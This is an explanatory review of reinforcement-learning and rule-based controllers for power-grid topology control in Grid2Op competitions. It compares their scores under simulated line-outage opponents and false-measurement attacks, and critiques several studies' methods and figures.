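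At that point, the Tutor simulates the 300 N-1 actions and looks for the one with the lowest maximum loading. If none is adequate, it tries the 62 actions from the attack-trained Teacher and then the other 146. The N-1 check seems to have been used mainly beforehand, to choose the 300 actions. It is unclear from the paper whether the Tutor repeats the check at each decision.

In the Senior, a neural network replaces this search. The network gives each of the 508 actions a probability, and the controller simulates them from most to least probable until it finds a suitable one. The simulations matter because the network's first choice often differs from the Tutor's. The Junior's first choice matched the Tutor's only about 37% of the time, although the Tutor's choice was among the Junior's top 20 suggestions 92% of the time.

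When every line's loading is below 0.8, both controllers also consider returning the grid to its original layout. For each substation they have changed, they simulate keeping the change and undoing it, then choose whichever gives the lower maximum loading.

### One lost line, two decisions

Suppose the opponent disconnects a line in the early evening and the load on another line rises to 108% of its limit. The attack lasts four hours, so neither controller can reconnect the first line during that time, and each has about 15 minutes to remove the overload.

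The Tutor simulates its 300 N-1 actions, finds that the best one would bring the maximum loading down to 0.84, and takes it. The Senior's first suggestion would leave the loading at 1.02. Its second involves a substation that is still in its cooldown period. The third would bring the loading to 0.88, so the Senior takes that and stops. (This assumes that "suitable" means below the 0.9 threshold, as in the group's later controllers.)

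The Senior's choice gives a slightly worse immediate result but took about a hundredth of the simulations. It could still turn out better, because the Tutor looks only one step ahead and the layout the Tutor chose may work poorly during the evening peak. When demand falls at night, both controllers check whether to undo the change, and when the attack ends, both reconnect the line.

Lehna and colleagues examined a real test week in July. The original Tutor, the improved Tutor and the Senior all completed it. On 13 July, both Tutors moved three substations away from the original layout, while the Senior moved only two. The improved Tutor then kept changing the layout, perhaps because the loading hovered around its 0.9 threshold. Operators of a real substation would not want such frequent switching.

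### What each addition was worth

Lehna and colleagues ran each controller on the 24 competition weeks with 30 random seeds, for a total of 720 weeks per controller. They also included an older expert system from RTE that looks for local paths around an overload and ranks the possible remedies.

| Controller | Mean score | Standard deviation | Range over 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
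| RTE expert system | 26.45 | 4.52 | 16.95 to 35.96 |
| Original Tutor | 38.44 | 4.19 | 30.46 to 47.42 |
| Tutor with N-1 actions | 41.88 | 4.11 | 34.54 to 51.61 |
| Tutor with N-1 actions and return to original layout | 48.90 | 4.67 | 41.80 to 58.23 |
| Senior with the same actions and return rule | 49.12 | 4.08 | 41.82 to 58.69 |

The N-1 actions raised the Tutor's score by 3.4 points and the return rule by another 7.0, a total gain of 27%. Replacing the Tutor's search with the trained network added 0.2 points. Based on the spread of the scores, the 95% confidence interval for that last difference is about −2 to +2.5 points.

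The return rule was the simplest addition and the most valuable. The gain from the N-1 actions is harder to interpret, because they gave the Tutor 300 more options as well as safer ones. Adding 300 ordinary actions instead would have shown how much the N-1 check itself contributed. The new actions led the Tutor to spread its changes more widely across substations. The original version had made more than 80% of its changes at just five.

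Learning had seemed more valuable in the competition, where binbinchen's Tutor scored 44.69 and its Senior 52.42. The improved rules may now do much of what the Senior had learned to do. Luck could also explain the difference, since a single run's score has a standard deviation of four or five points, and two equally good controllers could easily score six points apart. The new Senior may also have been less well trained than the old one.

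Testing a Senior with the original 208 actions and no return rule would help separate these explanations. Lehna and colleagues left out Huawei's own Senior, the obvious candidate, because it performed poorly on all 30 seeds with a newer version of Grid2Op. A similar software problem might explain why binbinchen scored only 3.96 in Chauhan and colleagues' practice weeks.

The seeds also vary only the test conditions. The study appears to use one trained Senior throughout, and another training run might produce a better or worse controller. Controllers tested with the same seed do not face identical attacks, though this should matter little over 720 weeks.

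Survival followed the same pattern as the scores. The Senior completed the same four weeks on every seed, two in May and two in July. The improved Tutor completed at least three of these on every seed (the paper reports four but names three), and no other controller completed any week on every seed. All the controllers did worse from November to March.

The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a trained network can replace most of a search without lowering the score. It doesn't compare pure rules with pure learning, because the Senior keeps the Tutor's thresholds, return rule and simulations, and its network was first trained to imitate the Tutor. The competition doesn't offer a pure comparison either. Marot and colleagues found that all of the top ten entries on the robustness track simulated actions before taking them and had cut their action lists to 1,000 or fewer.

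### Computation time

The Senior's clearest advantage was speed. In one randomly chosen run, it took less time per decision than the improved Tutor. The improved Tutor was considerably slower than the original Tutor, which could often stop after its first 62 actions. The comparison covers only the steps that all three controllers reached.

The Tutor's search time grows with the number of actions on its list. The Senior can stop as soon as it finds a suitable action, so a longer list adds little to its search time if the network ranks the actions well. Lehna and colleagues expect this difference to matter more on larger grids, and give it as one reason to keep developing learned controllers.

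Learned controllers also differ in speed. Chauhan and colleagues report that PowRL, which combines rules with reinforcement learning, had the shortest run time of the reinforcement learning controllers they compared on the hidden competition weeks.

### Rules and learning on a larger grid

The Fraunhofer group later moved to the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition, which also has an opponent. *HUGO* (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024) tested controllers on 52 weeks with 20 seeds each. A Senior that acted when a line reached 95% of its limit scored 37.13 and survived a median of 988 steps. Retrained to act at 85%, it scored 33.07 and survived 806 steps, so acting earlier did not help by itself.

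Adding a rule to the 95% Senior worked better, raising its score to 41.26 and its median survival to 1,232 steps. When the loading is between 85% and 95%, the controller simulates a move to each of 500 complete grid layouts and chooses the best, if that move brings the loading below 85%. These are the layouts in which a greedy controller had most often not needed to act. Most of the layouts used in the test differed from the original at only one or two substations, which fits the earlier success of the return rule.

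Learning made a larger difference in a 2025 experiment. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, used the same weeks, seeds and list of 2,030 actions. They trained graph neural networks, which process the grid as a set of connected components, to imitate a greedy controller:

| Controller | Mean score | Median steps survived |
|---|---|---|
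| Greedy search | 37.91 | 1,014 |
| Senior, trained by reinforcement learning | 39.40 | 1,026 |
| Network trained on the best action only | 38.28 | 1,048 |
| Network trained on the results of all actions | 43.84 | 1,293 |
| The same network with an N-1 check | 44.43 | 1,299 |

For the network trained on all the simulated actions, each action's target weight was proportional to exp((1 − ρ) / 0.01), where ρ is the highest loading that the action would leave. If two actions would leave loadings of 0.85 and 0.86, the first gets 2.7 times the weight of the second. The network therefore learns that the two are almost equally good, whereas a network trained only on the best action would learn that the second is wrong.

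Both networks used the same rules for acting, simulating and returning to the original layout, so the 5.6-point gap between them is good evidence that the training method mattered. Hassouna and colleagues suggest that the better network learned to favour actions that work in many situations. That network learned by imitation, however. The Senior's reinforcement learning again gave no clear advantage over greedy search, since its 1.5-point lead is within the variation between seeds.

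In this experiment, the controller runs the N-1 check during operation. It simulates the network's top ten actions under each possible line loss and picks the one with the best worst case. If every action could lead to an overload, it picks the one that works best with no further line loss. Hassouna and colleagues credit the check with improving performance, but the gain of 0.6 points is also too small to distinguish from chance, and the median score fell slightly.

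When a line was out, Grid2Op rejected the standard actions for rearranging the substation at either end, because those actions also assigned the disconnected line to a connection point. A controller could therefore lose many of its options after an attack, when it most needed them. All the controllers in the table correct this by removing the invalid part of the action. The correction raised the Senior's mean score from 37.13 to 39.40, a gain ten times the difference between the Senior and the improved Tutor in 2023.

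### Which lines and hours precede failure

High demand is the main warning sign on the 2020 grid. With the opponent switched off, Omnes and colleagues found a correlation of −0.5 between demand and the rate of change of the N-1 reward.

In a much larger analysis, *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) tested a do-nothing controller, the Senior and the controller from *HUGO* on the 2022 grid with its opponent active. They ran each controller through 1,662 training weeks ten times and collected 39,635 failures in total. The do-nothing controller failed in 99% of its runs, the Senior in 70% and the *HUGO* controller in 69%.

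They then grouped the failures by the state of the grid one step before each failure. A group marked by overloads and disconnected lines contained 56% of the do-nothing controller's failures, compared with 12% for each learned controller. About 60% of the learned controllers' failures fell into a group with many rearranged substations. This doesn't show that the rearrangements caused the blackouts, because a controller that responds to trouble by changing substations will usually have changed several by the time it fails.

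Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues also trained a model to predict failures from the state of the grid. It distinguished failing from surviving grids 87% of the time. Of its 30 most useful inputs, 16 recorded how long a line had been overloaded. The hour of the day was also among the 30, but the ranking doesn't show which hours were dangerous. A sudden attack can bring down a grid that looked safe a few minutes earlier, and warnings were less reliable 25 minutes before a failure, when the model still gave survival an average probability of 38%.

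The attacks were also concentrated in one part of the grid, which contains 10 of the 23 attackable lines. The clearest case, however, is outside that part, on the line between substations 21 and 22. When the opponent disconnects this line, the lines between substations 18 and 21 overload, causing a cascade in fewer than three steps. The controllers could not reduce demand, and only one generator, at substation 18, could supply the area.

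Attacks on this line caused 4,057 of the failures, or about 10%. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues call it a design error in the benchmark, and Hassouna and colleagues left the line out of their N-1 check. Losing the line ends the week however good the controller is, so some of the variation in scores on this grid comes from how often the opponent happens to attack it.

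## Outages at every step, and false readings in place of outages

Most Grid2Op experiments remove one line at a time and give the controller accurate information about the grid. Two studies each change one of these conditions. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2024 study by Benjamin Peter and Mert Korkali of the University of Missouri, the opponent can disconnect many lines at every step. Tjhay and colleagues falsify the measurements the controller receives but don't disconnect any lines.

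### An opponent that can attack every five minutes

Peter and Korkali wanted their opponent to represent a natural disaster that keeps getting worse. At each step, it compares the loading ρ of every attackable line with a threshold and follows this rule:

- if any lines are at or above the threshold, disconnect all of them
- if no line is, disconnect every attackable line

The test grid had 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. Any of the lines could be attacked, and the load on the system was raised by 25%.

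The second part of the rule disconnects every line, so no generator can supply a load at another substation and the scenario ends at once. Taken literally, the rule also penalizes good control, because a controller that brought every line below the threshold would lose the whole grid at the next step. Keeping one line heavily loaded would be safer.

Losing one line per step would also end a scenario quickly if the lines stayed out. Connecting 14 substations takes at least 13 lines, so this grid can lose at most seven before it splits. The eighth attack would cause a blackout within about 40 minutes, whatever the controller did.

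To last longer, a controller would have to reconnect lines as fast as the opponent removed them, even though it can switch only one line per step by default and cannot reconnect a line under attack. Peter and Korkali do not state how long their attacks last, what the threshold is, or whether the opponent has a budget.

### Two policies for calm and critical conditions

The controller consists of two neural networks, both trained with PPO. A general policy acts while every line is below a loading threshold, and a critical policy takes over when any line exceeds it. A graph neural network reduces the grid observation to 128 numbers, which both policies take as input. The critical policy has twice as many units in each layer as the general policy and ten times its learning rate.

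The reward at step t is

R = action reward + α × log(t + 1) − β × (number of lines above the threshold)

where α and β set the weight of survival and overloads. The action reward is large for doing nothing, small for a minimal change, and negative for other actions. This seems an odd choice for a controller that has to deal with disasters, but Peter and Korkali found that a fairly conservative policy survived longer.

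They also tried training the controller to minimise cascading failures. The controller often let one catastrophic failure end the scenario quickly, before more failures could accumulate. This lowered the cascade count but left the grid worse off, so they made survival the main goal.

The paper probably swaps the labels of two training settings, so anyone repeating the experiment should check them. It lists a discount factor of 0.001 or less, which would make the controller ignore almost everything after the next reward, and a value of 0.999 for the entropy coefficient, which controls how much the controller explores.

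### Why the survival figures are hard to interpret

Peter and Korkali used N-k contingency screening, which extends the N-1 check to the loss of k lines together. With the opponent active, they simulated every combination of one to five initial line losses, from 20 single lines to 15,504 sets of five. Each run covered up to 100 steps, or a little over eight hours.

| Lines lost at the start | Dual-policy controller, mean steps | Do nothing, mean steps |
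|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

The do-nothing results fall as more lines are lost, as expected, but the controller's results are slightly better with five lines missing than with one. Peter and Korkali credit the controller's ability to adjust to the initial outages, but that would not explain why it did better with more lines missing.

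The grid's layout makes the figures even harder to explain. In the standard version of this grid, a single line connects one generator to the rest. Under Grid2Op's usual rules, losing that line cuts off the generator and ends the scenario. The line is in 5% of the single-line cases and 25% of the five-line sets, so the average should be at most about 95 steps after one initial loss and 75 after five. The controller averaged 95.10 steps after one loss, almost exactly the limit, but 99.11 after five, far above it.

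Some of the initial disconnections may never have taken effect. The simulator may have rejected them whenever k was above 1, because of the limit of one line switch per step, leaving the grid intact. But then the do-nothing results should also have stopped falling, unless the two sets of runs used different settings. Alternatively, the controller may have been able to reconnect the lines before the simulator checked whether the scenario was over.

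A budget might explain why the opponent did so little damage, because attacking all 20 lines would use a lot of it. If Grid2Op cancelled those attacks, a controller that kept every line below the threshold would face no attacks. Keeping lines below the threshold would still be a useful skill, but a very different one from surviving the loss of every line.

Other results on a 14-substation grid are another reason for caution. The controllers that van der Sar and colleagues trained with attacks survived an average of about three single-line attacks. Peter and Korkali's controllers would have survived around a hundred attacks, and on a more heavily loaded grid.

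The only baseline is a controller that does nothing. A controller that only reconnected lines would have been a better comparison, because fast reconnection may account for much of the survival. Peter and Korkali also don't report results for one policy acting alone, so it is unclear whether dividing the work between two policies helped. They rightly describe the study as a proof of concept.

Survival time is also a crude measure of how well a controller handles a disaster. When a storm takes down much of a real grid, operators may cut off some customers to save the rest, or let the grid split into parts that can run separately. Grid2Op would normally count either as a blackout. Measuring how much demand is still supplied after each loss would be more informative than counting the steps before the first customer loses power.

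### Changing what the controller sees

Tjhay and colleagues start from the European Union's AI Act, which requires AI systems in high-risk sectors to be robust and resilient but does not give detailed methods for measuring robustness or resilience. They test controllers with "perturbation agents", programs that alter the controller's observation before it chooses an action. The flows on the grid stay the same until the controller responds.

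They use three kinds of perturbation agent. One makes random changes, much as faulty sensors might. Another uses gradients, which measure how the controller's output responds to small changes in each reading, to find the most damaging direction in which to change the readings. The third is the attacker mentioned earlier, which is trained by reinforcement learning. They tested a controller that resulted from the work in *Managing power grids through topology actions*.

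Tjhay and colleagues define robustness by how stable the controller's behaviour remains and how much reward it loses under false readings. Resilience is how well it recovers after its performance has dropped. The two can be illustrated with simple formulas. Write r(t) for the reward at step t with true readings and r′(t) for the reward with false ones:

reward impact = sum of [r(t) − r′(t)] over the run

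recovery time = steps from the first drop in reward until r′(t) is close to r(t) again

Suppose a controller normally earns 10 units per step. After a false reading, controller X falls to 8 for 30 steps, and controller Y falls to 2 for three steps. X loses 60 units in total and takes two and a half hours to recover, while Y loses 24 units and recovers in 15 minutes. X is more robust if the measure is the largest drop, but Y is more robust if the measure is the total loss.

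Stability can be measured as the share of steps at which the false reading changes the controller's action. A changed action isn't always harmful, because it may be just as good as the original. A controller never recovers from a blackout, so averaging a recovery measure over only the runs that recovered would leave out the worst failures.

The tests exposed weaknesses in the controller. Tjhay and colleagues write that recovery took longer under the gradient-based attack, but their results only partly support this. Their choice of metrics may be a more lasting contribution than any ranking of the attacks.

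AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, uses the same approach. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report on the project's work up to September 2025, describes an evaluation framework with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The framework includes perturbation agents that simulate cyberattacks and failures, and it measures resilience by recovery afterwards.

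### How small false readings can change an action

An earlier paper, *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021), describes in more detail such an attack on a learned topology controller in an L2RPN environment. The attacker cannot disconnect a line or see the controller's parameters, but it can send readings to the controller and observe the output.

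Write s for the true readings, δ for the false amounts added to them, and π for the controller's policy. At each step, the attacker tries to solve

maximise d(π(s + δ), π(s)), with the size of δ no greater than ε

where d measures how far the output has moved and ε limits the size of the change. The limit is meant to keep the attack from being noticed.

To find δ without the controller's parameters, the attacker raises one reading by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

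slope for reading i ≈ [L(s + h on reading i) − L(s − h on reading i)] / 2h

where L is the attacker's objective. It repeats this for every reading and moves each one a small distance in the more damaging direction. One round with 100 readings takes 200 queries. Chen and colleagues report that finding an attack took less than half a second per step, which is easily fast enough for a grid that makes decisions every five minutes.

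The attacker needs a lot of access. If it saw only the final switching action, most small changes would have no visible effect, and the slopes would be zero. The method works best when the attacker can also see the values or probabilities the controller assigns to each possible action.

Chen and colleagues compared this attack with random noise of the same size in 200 tests:

| Readings | Mean reward | Mean steps survived |
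|---|---|---|
| True | 202.38 | 17.87 |
| Random noise | 168.80 | 14.41 |
| Targeted false readings | 42.14 | 4.86 |

Targeted false readings cut the controller's reward by 79% and its survival by 73%, while random noise cut each by less than a fifth. But the controller was weak even with true readings, lasting only about 90 minutes, so the experiment offers little evidence of how a competition winner would cope.

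The reported spread is also wrong. The paper gives a standard deviation of 495.1 steps under random noise, which is impossible for 200 survival times with an average of 14.41. If the reported figures are variances, the standard deviations are about 12 steps with true readings, 22 with random noise and 4 with targeted readings. The drop in survival time under the targeted attack would then be far too large to be due to chance, but the drop under random noise could be.

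Chen and colleagues found that the controller gave its best few actions very similar values, so a slight change in the readings could alter its choice. Actions with similar values should have similar results, so the shorter survival suggests that the estimated values poorly predicted what the actions would do on the real grid.

They also tested controllers on a different task, regulating voltage on a 39-bus network. False readings lowered the average reward of an optimising controller from −1.41 to −2.44, and those of two learned controllers from −2.91 to −15.44 and from −1.42 to −8.21. The optimising controller used an approximate model of the grid, which may have kept its actions more sensible. This is some evidence that learned controllers are more sensitive to false readings than optimising ones, but the gap may not be the same for topology control.

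### The same line under both attacks

The earlier grid with three identical parallel lines shows how the attacks differ. The lines carry 240 MW in total, with limits of 100 MW each for A and B and 125 MW for C.

| Event | Flows shown for A, B and C (MW) | True flows on A, B and C (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker disconnects A | 0, 120, 120 | 0, 120, 120 |
| An attacker falsifies A's reading | 120, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80 |
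| The controller opens A in response | Depends on the attacker | 0, 120, 120 |

In the first row, the controller has accurate information about a damaged grid and has to reduce the load on B before the overload protection disconnects it. In the second row, every line is within its limit, but A appears to be 20% over. If the controller opens A to protect it, B becomes overloaded by the same amount as in the physical attack.

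The controller can recover from its own mistake more easily in one respect, because no attack prevents it from reconnecting A once the cooldown ends. But it also has to realise that it should reconnect A, which is difficult if the attacker is still falsifying the readings.

A controller that simulated the action first would reject it. Even with the false reading, the three flows add up to 280 MW, so the simulation would put 140 MW on B after A opened, well above its limit. To get around this check, the attacker could show flows of 120, 35 and 35 MW. The simulation would then predict 95 MW each for B and C, which looks safe.

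Those readings would be suspicious for other reasons. Identical parallel lines should carry equal flows, and the total is 50 MW below the power the generators are sending. An attacker would have to falsify more meters to hide the discrepancy. The 5% limit that Chen and colleagues used in the voltage tests would rule out changes this large. However, a small change can still matter when a line is near the loading at which a controller starts to act.

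False readings can also hide a real problem. If A has failed and B carries 120 MW, a reading of 95 MW on B might lead the controller to do nothing. Protection equipment in the simulator responds to the true current, so B would still trip. Testing this combination requires attacking both the lines and the readings.

### Defences against outages and false readings

Controllers defend against a physical outage through the preventive and corrective control described earlier. Omnes and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, hoped to encourage both by training with line disconnections. More accurate meters would not change B's overload in the first row of the table.

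Tjhay and colleagues discuss protecting the meters and training the controller on altered observations as defenses against false readings. Operators can also check readings against one another and against the physics of the grid. Chen and colleagues recommend testing for false data before a controller goes into service, and suggest that a "digital twin", a simulation that runs alongside the real grid, could help monitor the controller afterwards. They did not run their attack against a working detector, so it is unclear how often such checks would have caught it.

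An N-1 secure grid has some protection against false measurements too, because a controller that wrongly opened one line would not cause an overload. That margin might not cover a second wrong action, or a large change in generation based on a false measurement.

Adversarial training is less likely to carry over between the two fields, although both use the term. Pan and colleagues' hardened KAIST controller always received accurate readings of the grid's state when it was attacked, so its results don't show how it would respond to a false overload. A controller that had learned to ignore suspicious readings might have no good response to a real outage, and might even be slower to respond, because the sudden changes in flow after an outage can look like bad data.

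## Attacks in three regions at once on the 118-bus grid

In the 2020 robustness competition, the opponent attacked one line at a time on a grid of 36 substations. The 2022 competition used the full 118-substation network, usually called the 118-bus grid, but the opponent still attacked one line at a time. In 2023 the organisers divided this grid into three regions, and the opponent could keep one line out of service in each.

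### What changed between the competitions

| | 2020 robustness track | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substations | 36 | 118 | 118 |
| Lines | 59 | 186 | 186 |
| Generators | 22 | 62 | 62 |
| Batteries | None | 7 | Yes |
| Topology actions | 66,918 | 72,958 | About 75,000 |
| Attacked lines at once | One | One | Up to three, one per region |

Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022) write in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* that the 2022 opponent disconnected a random line from a fixed list at random times. Artelys, a French company that entered the 2023 competition, presents the three regions as new that year in its white paper *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) give the clearest account of the regional attacks in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*. They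 tested controllers on what appears to be the same grid.

Planned maintenance continues during the attacks, so more than three lines can be out at once.

According to van der Sar and colleagues, wind and solar supplied about 40% of the electricity in the 2022 scenarios, and fossil fuels supplied less than 3%. The 2023 scenarios had 30% renewables, based on plans for France in 2035. A large share of wind and solar makes it harder to respond to an attack, because a controller can reduce their output but can't raise it. If a lost line leaves a region short of power, the shortfall has to be met by other generators or by batteries, which eventually run out.

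### Why simultaneous outages are harder

Suppose four identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW in total, or 60 MW each. If one fails, the other three carry 80 MW each, so the grid is N-1 secure. If two fail together, the remaining two carry 120 MW each and are overloaded.

A controller that calculated the two losses separately would miss the overload. Each loss alone adds 20 MW to every other line, so adding the two effects puts each remaining line at 100 MW, exactly its limit. This calculation leaves out the power that each lost line would have picked up from the other, which the remaining lines must also carry.

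The line-outage factors from earlier can account for this. For two lost lines e and f, let x(e) and x(f) be the flows that the rest of the grid has to absorb:

x(e) = old flow on e + L(e, f) × x(f)

x(f) = old flow on f + L(f, e) × x(e)

new flow on ℓ = old flow on ℓ + L(ℓ, e) × x(e) + L(ℓ, f) × x(f)

In the example, every factor is 1/3. Solving the first two equations gives x(e) = x(f) = 90 MW, and the new flow on each remaining line is 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 MW.

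If e and f are far apart, L(e, f) and L(f, e) are close to zero and the two effects add up. The limit of one attack per region rules out many of the most dangerous pairs, such as two neighbouring lines that supply the same town. Three regional attacks are therefore usually milder than three outages anywhere on the grid, although lines on either side of a regional border can still serve as backups for each other.

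The controller also has many more cases to prepare for. With eight attackable lines in each region, it could face 24 single outages, 192 pairs and 512 sets of three. An N-1 check covers only the 24 single outages.

How often attacks overlap depends on the opponent's settings. With the defaults described earlier, Grid2Op's multi-area opponent attacks each region about once a day, or about 21 times a week across the grid. Only about six of those attacks begin while another attacked line is still out, so much of the added difficulty may come from three times as many attacks, with less time to recover between them.

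### One action per region

In the regional version, the usual limit of one line switch and one substation change per step applies to each region separately. If three attacks each caused an overload that needed a substation change, a controller could make all three changes in one step under the regional limit, instead of the three steps it would need under the usual limit.

The regional limit doesn't help when one region needs two substation changes, because the second still has to wait for the next step. The best way to relieve an overload may also be to act in a neighbouring region that needs its action for another emergency.

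Choosing the actions is also harder. If the 75,000 topology actions were divided equally, each region would have 25,000, and there would be almost 16 trillion ways to combine one from each. A controller can avoid this search by choosing an action for each region separately, but the choices may conflict. Suppose the actions for two regions both divert power onto the same line, which is at 80% of its limit. Either action alone would raise it to 95%, but together they would raise it to 110%. The controller therefore needs to simulate the combination before using it.

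Redispatch can help because it changes generation across several regions at once.

### The 2022 competition

*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, the organisers' design paper, includes a simple example controller for entrants to improve on. The controller reconnects lines by rule and uses a neural network to limit renewable output and operate the batteries. It worked best when the network acted only after a line reached 99% of its limit. It scored 26.80 on the test scenarios, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The organisers also combined 14 trained versions by simulating the actions they suggested and choosing the best, but this scored only 24.47.

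The top three entries used very different methods. enliteAI, the company of Dorfer and colleagues, won with a learned topology controller combined with redispatch. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the second-placed team searched 314 topology actions and used an optimiser for redispatch, after finding that its learned controllers did no better. The third-placed controller tried 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatch at each step and never rearranged a substation.

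The winner's method is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Dorfer and colleagues first cut the 72,958 topology actions to the 2,000 that a brute-force search chose most often. During training, their program starts a search whenever a line passes 98% of its limit. Each branch of the search applies a topology action and then simulates the grid until a line passes 98% again.

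To decide which action a to explore next, the program picks the one with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

where Q(a) is the average result found so far after that action, P(a) is the network's probability for it, and c controls how much the program explores. The program therefore tries the network's favourites early, but moves on if they turn out badly. It stops once it has found enough actions that keep the grid safe for a while, then takes the one that leads to the longest survival. The network learns to imitate these choices.

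The program assumes that grid conditions will stay much the same when it evaluates a search branch. Dorfer and colleagues consider this reasonable except for unforeseeable events, which would include an attack. The search therefore tries to relieve the current overload and does not prepare specifically for the next outage. Dorfer and colleagues mention that an N-1 check could help decide when to act, but their experiments base that decision only on the current loading.

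In the final controller, the network proposes topology actions while a separate program searches for a change in generation (redispatch). If either one brings every line below 98%, the controller uses it. If both do, it uses the topology action because that costs nothing. If neither does, it calculates a new redispatch for each of the network's top five actions and picks the best combination.

Dorfer and colleagues tested their controllers on 52 weeks with ten random seeds each, with the opponent active:

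| Controller | Steps survived | Time per step | Redispatch and curtailment per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 19.2% | 9 ms | 0 MW |
| Network's first choice | 50.4% | 13 ms | 0 MW |
| Search of all 2,000 actions | 61.1% | 153 ms | 0 MW |
| Best of network's top 25 | 65.3% | 34 ms | 0 MW |
| Redispatch alone | 74.5% | 31 ms | 989 MW |
| Network's top 5 with redispatch | 82.1% | 53 ms | 396 MW |
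| Full tree search with knowledge of the future | 76.9% | 1,714 ms | 0 MW |

Redispatch alone kept the grid running longer than any topology controller that could be used in practice. By contrast, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' optimiser alone did worse than doing nothing. Adding topology actions to redispatch raised survival by almost eight percentage points and cut the average change in generation by 60%.

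Searching only the network's top 25 actions also gave better results than searching all 2,000. The full search looks only one step ahead, so the network had probably learned which actions would still be useful later.

Even the tree search with access to future data lost 23% of the steps. Some attacks, such as those on the line between substations 21 and 22, may be impossible to survive with these 2,000 topology actions alone.

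The number of weeks each controller completed cannot be determined from the survival figures. Dorfer and colleagues also report no runs without the opponent, so it is unclear how many failures the attacks caused.

### The 2023 competition

The LJN controller, from the company La Javaness, and the Artelys controller stood out in 2023. Both were based on Lehna and colleagues' version of the Teacher, Tutor, Junior and Senior method and used an optimiser for redispatch.

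According to van der Sar and colleagues, LJN's developers prepared it for attacks by using three Teachers to build its list of actions. The first found actions for ordinary overloads, the second found actions to take after an attack, and the third looked for actions that would limit the damage from a possible future attack. The list therefore covered both corrective and preventive control.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, give the reward used to train LJN:

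reward = 2 − highest loading − penalty

with a bonus of 0.1 for doing nothing. The penalty is 0 up to a loading of 0.8, 1 up to 0.9, 2 up to 0.95, 3 up to 1, and 5 above that. Reducing the highest loading from 0.81 to 0.79 therefore raises the reward from 0.19 to 1.21. This encourages the controller to keep every line at or below 80% of its limit, which leaves room for rerouted power after an attack.

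Artelys divided the work among several programs. One determines whether the grid needs intervention, another proposes a topology action, and a third adds redispatch if that action isn't enough. A fourth returns the grid to its original layout when conditions allow. This last program makes good use of the regional limit because it can undo an earlier change in one region while the controller handles an emergency in another.

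The competition also asked controllers to raise an alert when they might be unable to handle a line loss within the next hour. Weak controllers should raise alerts often, though a perfect one would never need to. The resulting assistant score rewards controllers for identifying their own weaknesses before an attack.

Artelys gives these final scores, without naming the other two teams:

| Entry | Total | Operation | Renewables | Assistant |
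|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The totals fit weights of 60% for operation, 15% for renewables and 25% for the assistant score. Artelys won because of its assistant score, which reflects how well it predicted its own failures. Without that score, the second entry would have led by about 69.2 to 66.2. The second entry also had a slightly higher operation score, the part of the total that depends on avoiding blackouts.

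Artelys claims state-of-the-art survival rates but doesn't give the figures or the number of completed weeks.

Sources disagree about who won. Artelys places itself first on the hidden test scenarios, while van der Sar and colleagues place LJN first and Artelys second. Van der Sar and colleagues describe the event as a repeat of the 2022 competition linked to TU Delft, so they may mean a different 2023 contest from the one with three regions. However, Dogoulis and Cordy call LJN an adaptation of the winning solution to the competition Artelys describes. The final prize might have depended on more than the leaderboard, but none of these sources mentions that.

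A separate track tested how well controllers adapted to a more realistic simulator. The Artelys controller's score, without the assistant part, fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining. This partial recovery is encouraging, but the track tested adaptation to a change in the simulated physics, not in the attacks.

### A learned controller under regional attacks

Dogoulis and Cordy wanted to avoid simulating thousands of actions whenever a line neared its limit. Their controller uses one neural network to predict the highest loading after each possible action and another to choose among the most promising actions.

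The first network gives each action a a score:

s(a) = −predicted highest loading / τ

where τ controls how strongly the controller favours lower loadings. The controller keeps the 512 actions with the best scores out of 73,357. It then adds β × s(a) to the second network's own score for each action, where β sets the weight of the prediction, and converts the results into probabilities.

The weights exp(s(a)) form a Gibbs distribution, hence the "Gibbs prior" in the title. They work like the weights that Hassouna and colleagues used to train their network, but use predicted loadings instead of simulated ones.

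In the method Dogoulis and Cordy call "risk-informed", risk is only the highest line loading at the next step. An action that leaves every line at 85% scores better than one that leaves the most heavily loaded line at 88%, even if an attack would collapse the grid after the first action but not after the second.

They tested the controller on three grids, using five unseen weeks of 2,017 steps for each:

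| Grid | Attacks | PPO, mean steps | New controller, mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | None described | 1,679.0 | 2,017.0 |
| 36 substations | None | 1,390.8 | 1,774.2 |
| 118 substations | Up to one line per region | 113.4 | 435.4 |

On the attacked grid, the new controller lasted almost four times as long as the PPO controller, a learned controller without the risk predictions, but that was only a day and a half of a week-long scenario. A version of LJN restricted to topology actions lasted 717.6 steps, or about two and a half days. The new controller was 2.5 times faster, taking 32 milliseconds per step compared with 81.

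Part of LJN's advantage may come from the regional rules, which allow a controller to act in all three regions at once. Dogoulis and Cordy's controller takes only one action at a time, and they acknowledge that this explains some of the gap. The full LJN controller also has redispatch, so its result here probably understates what it can do.

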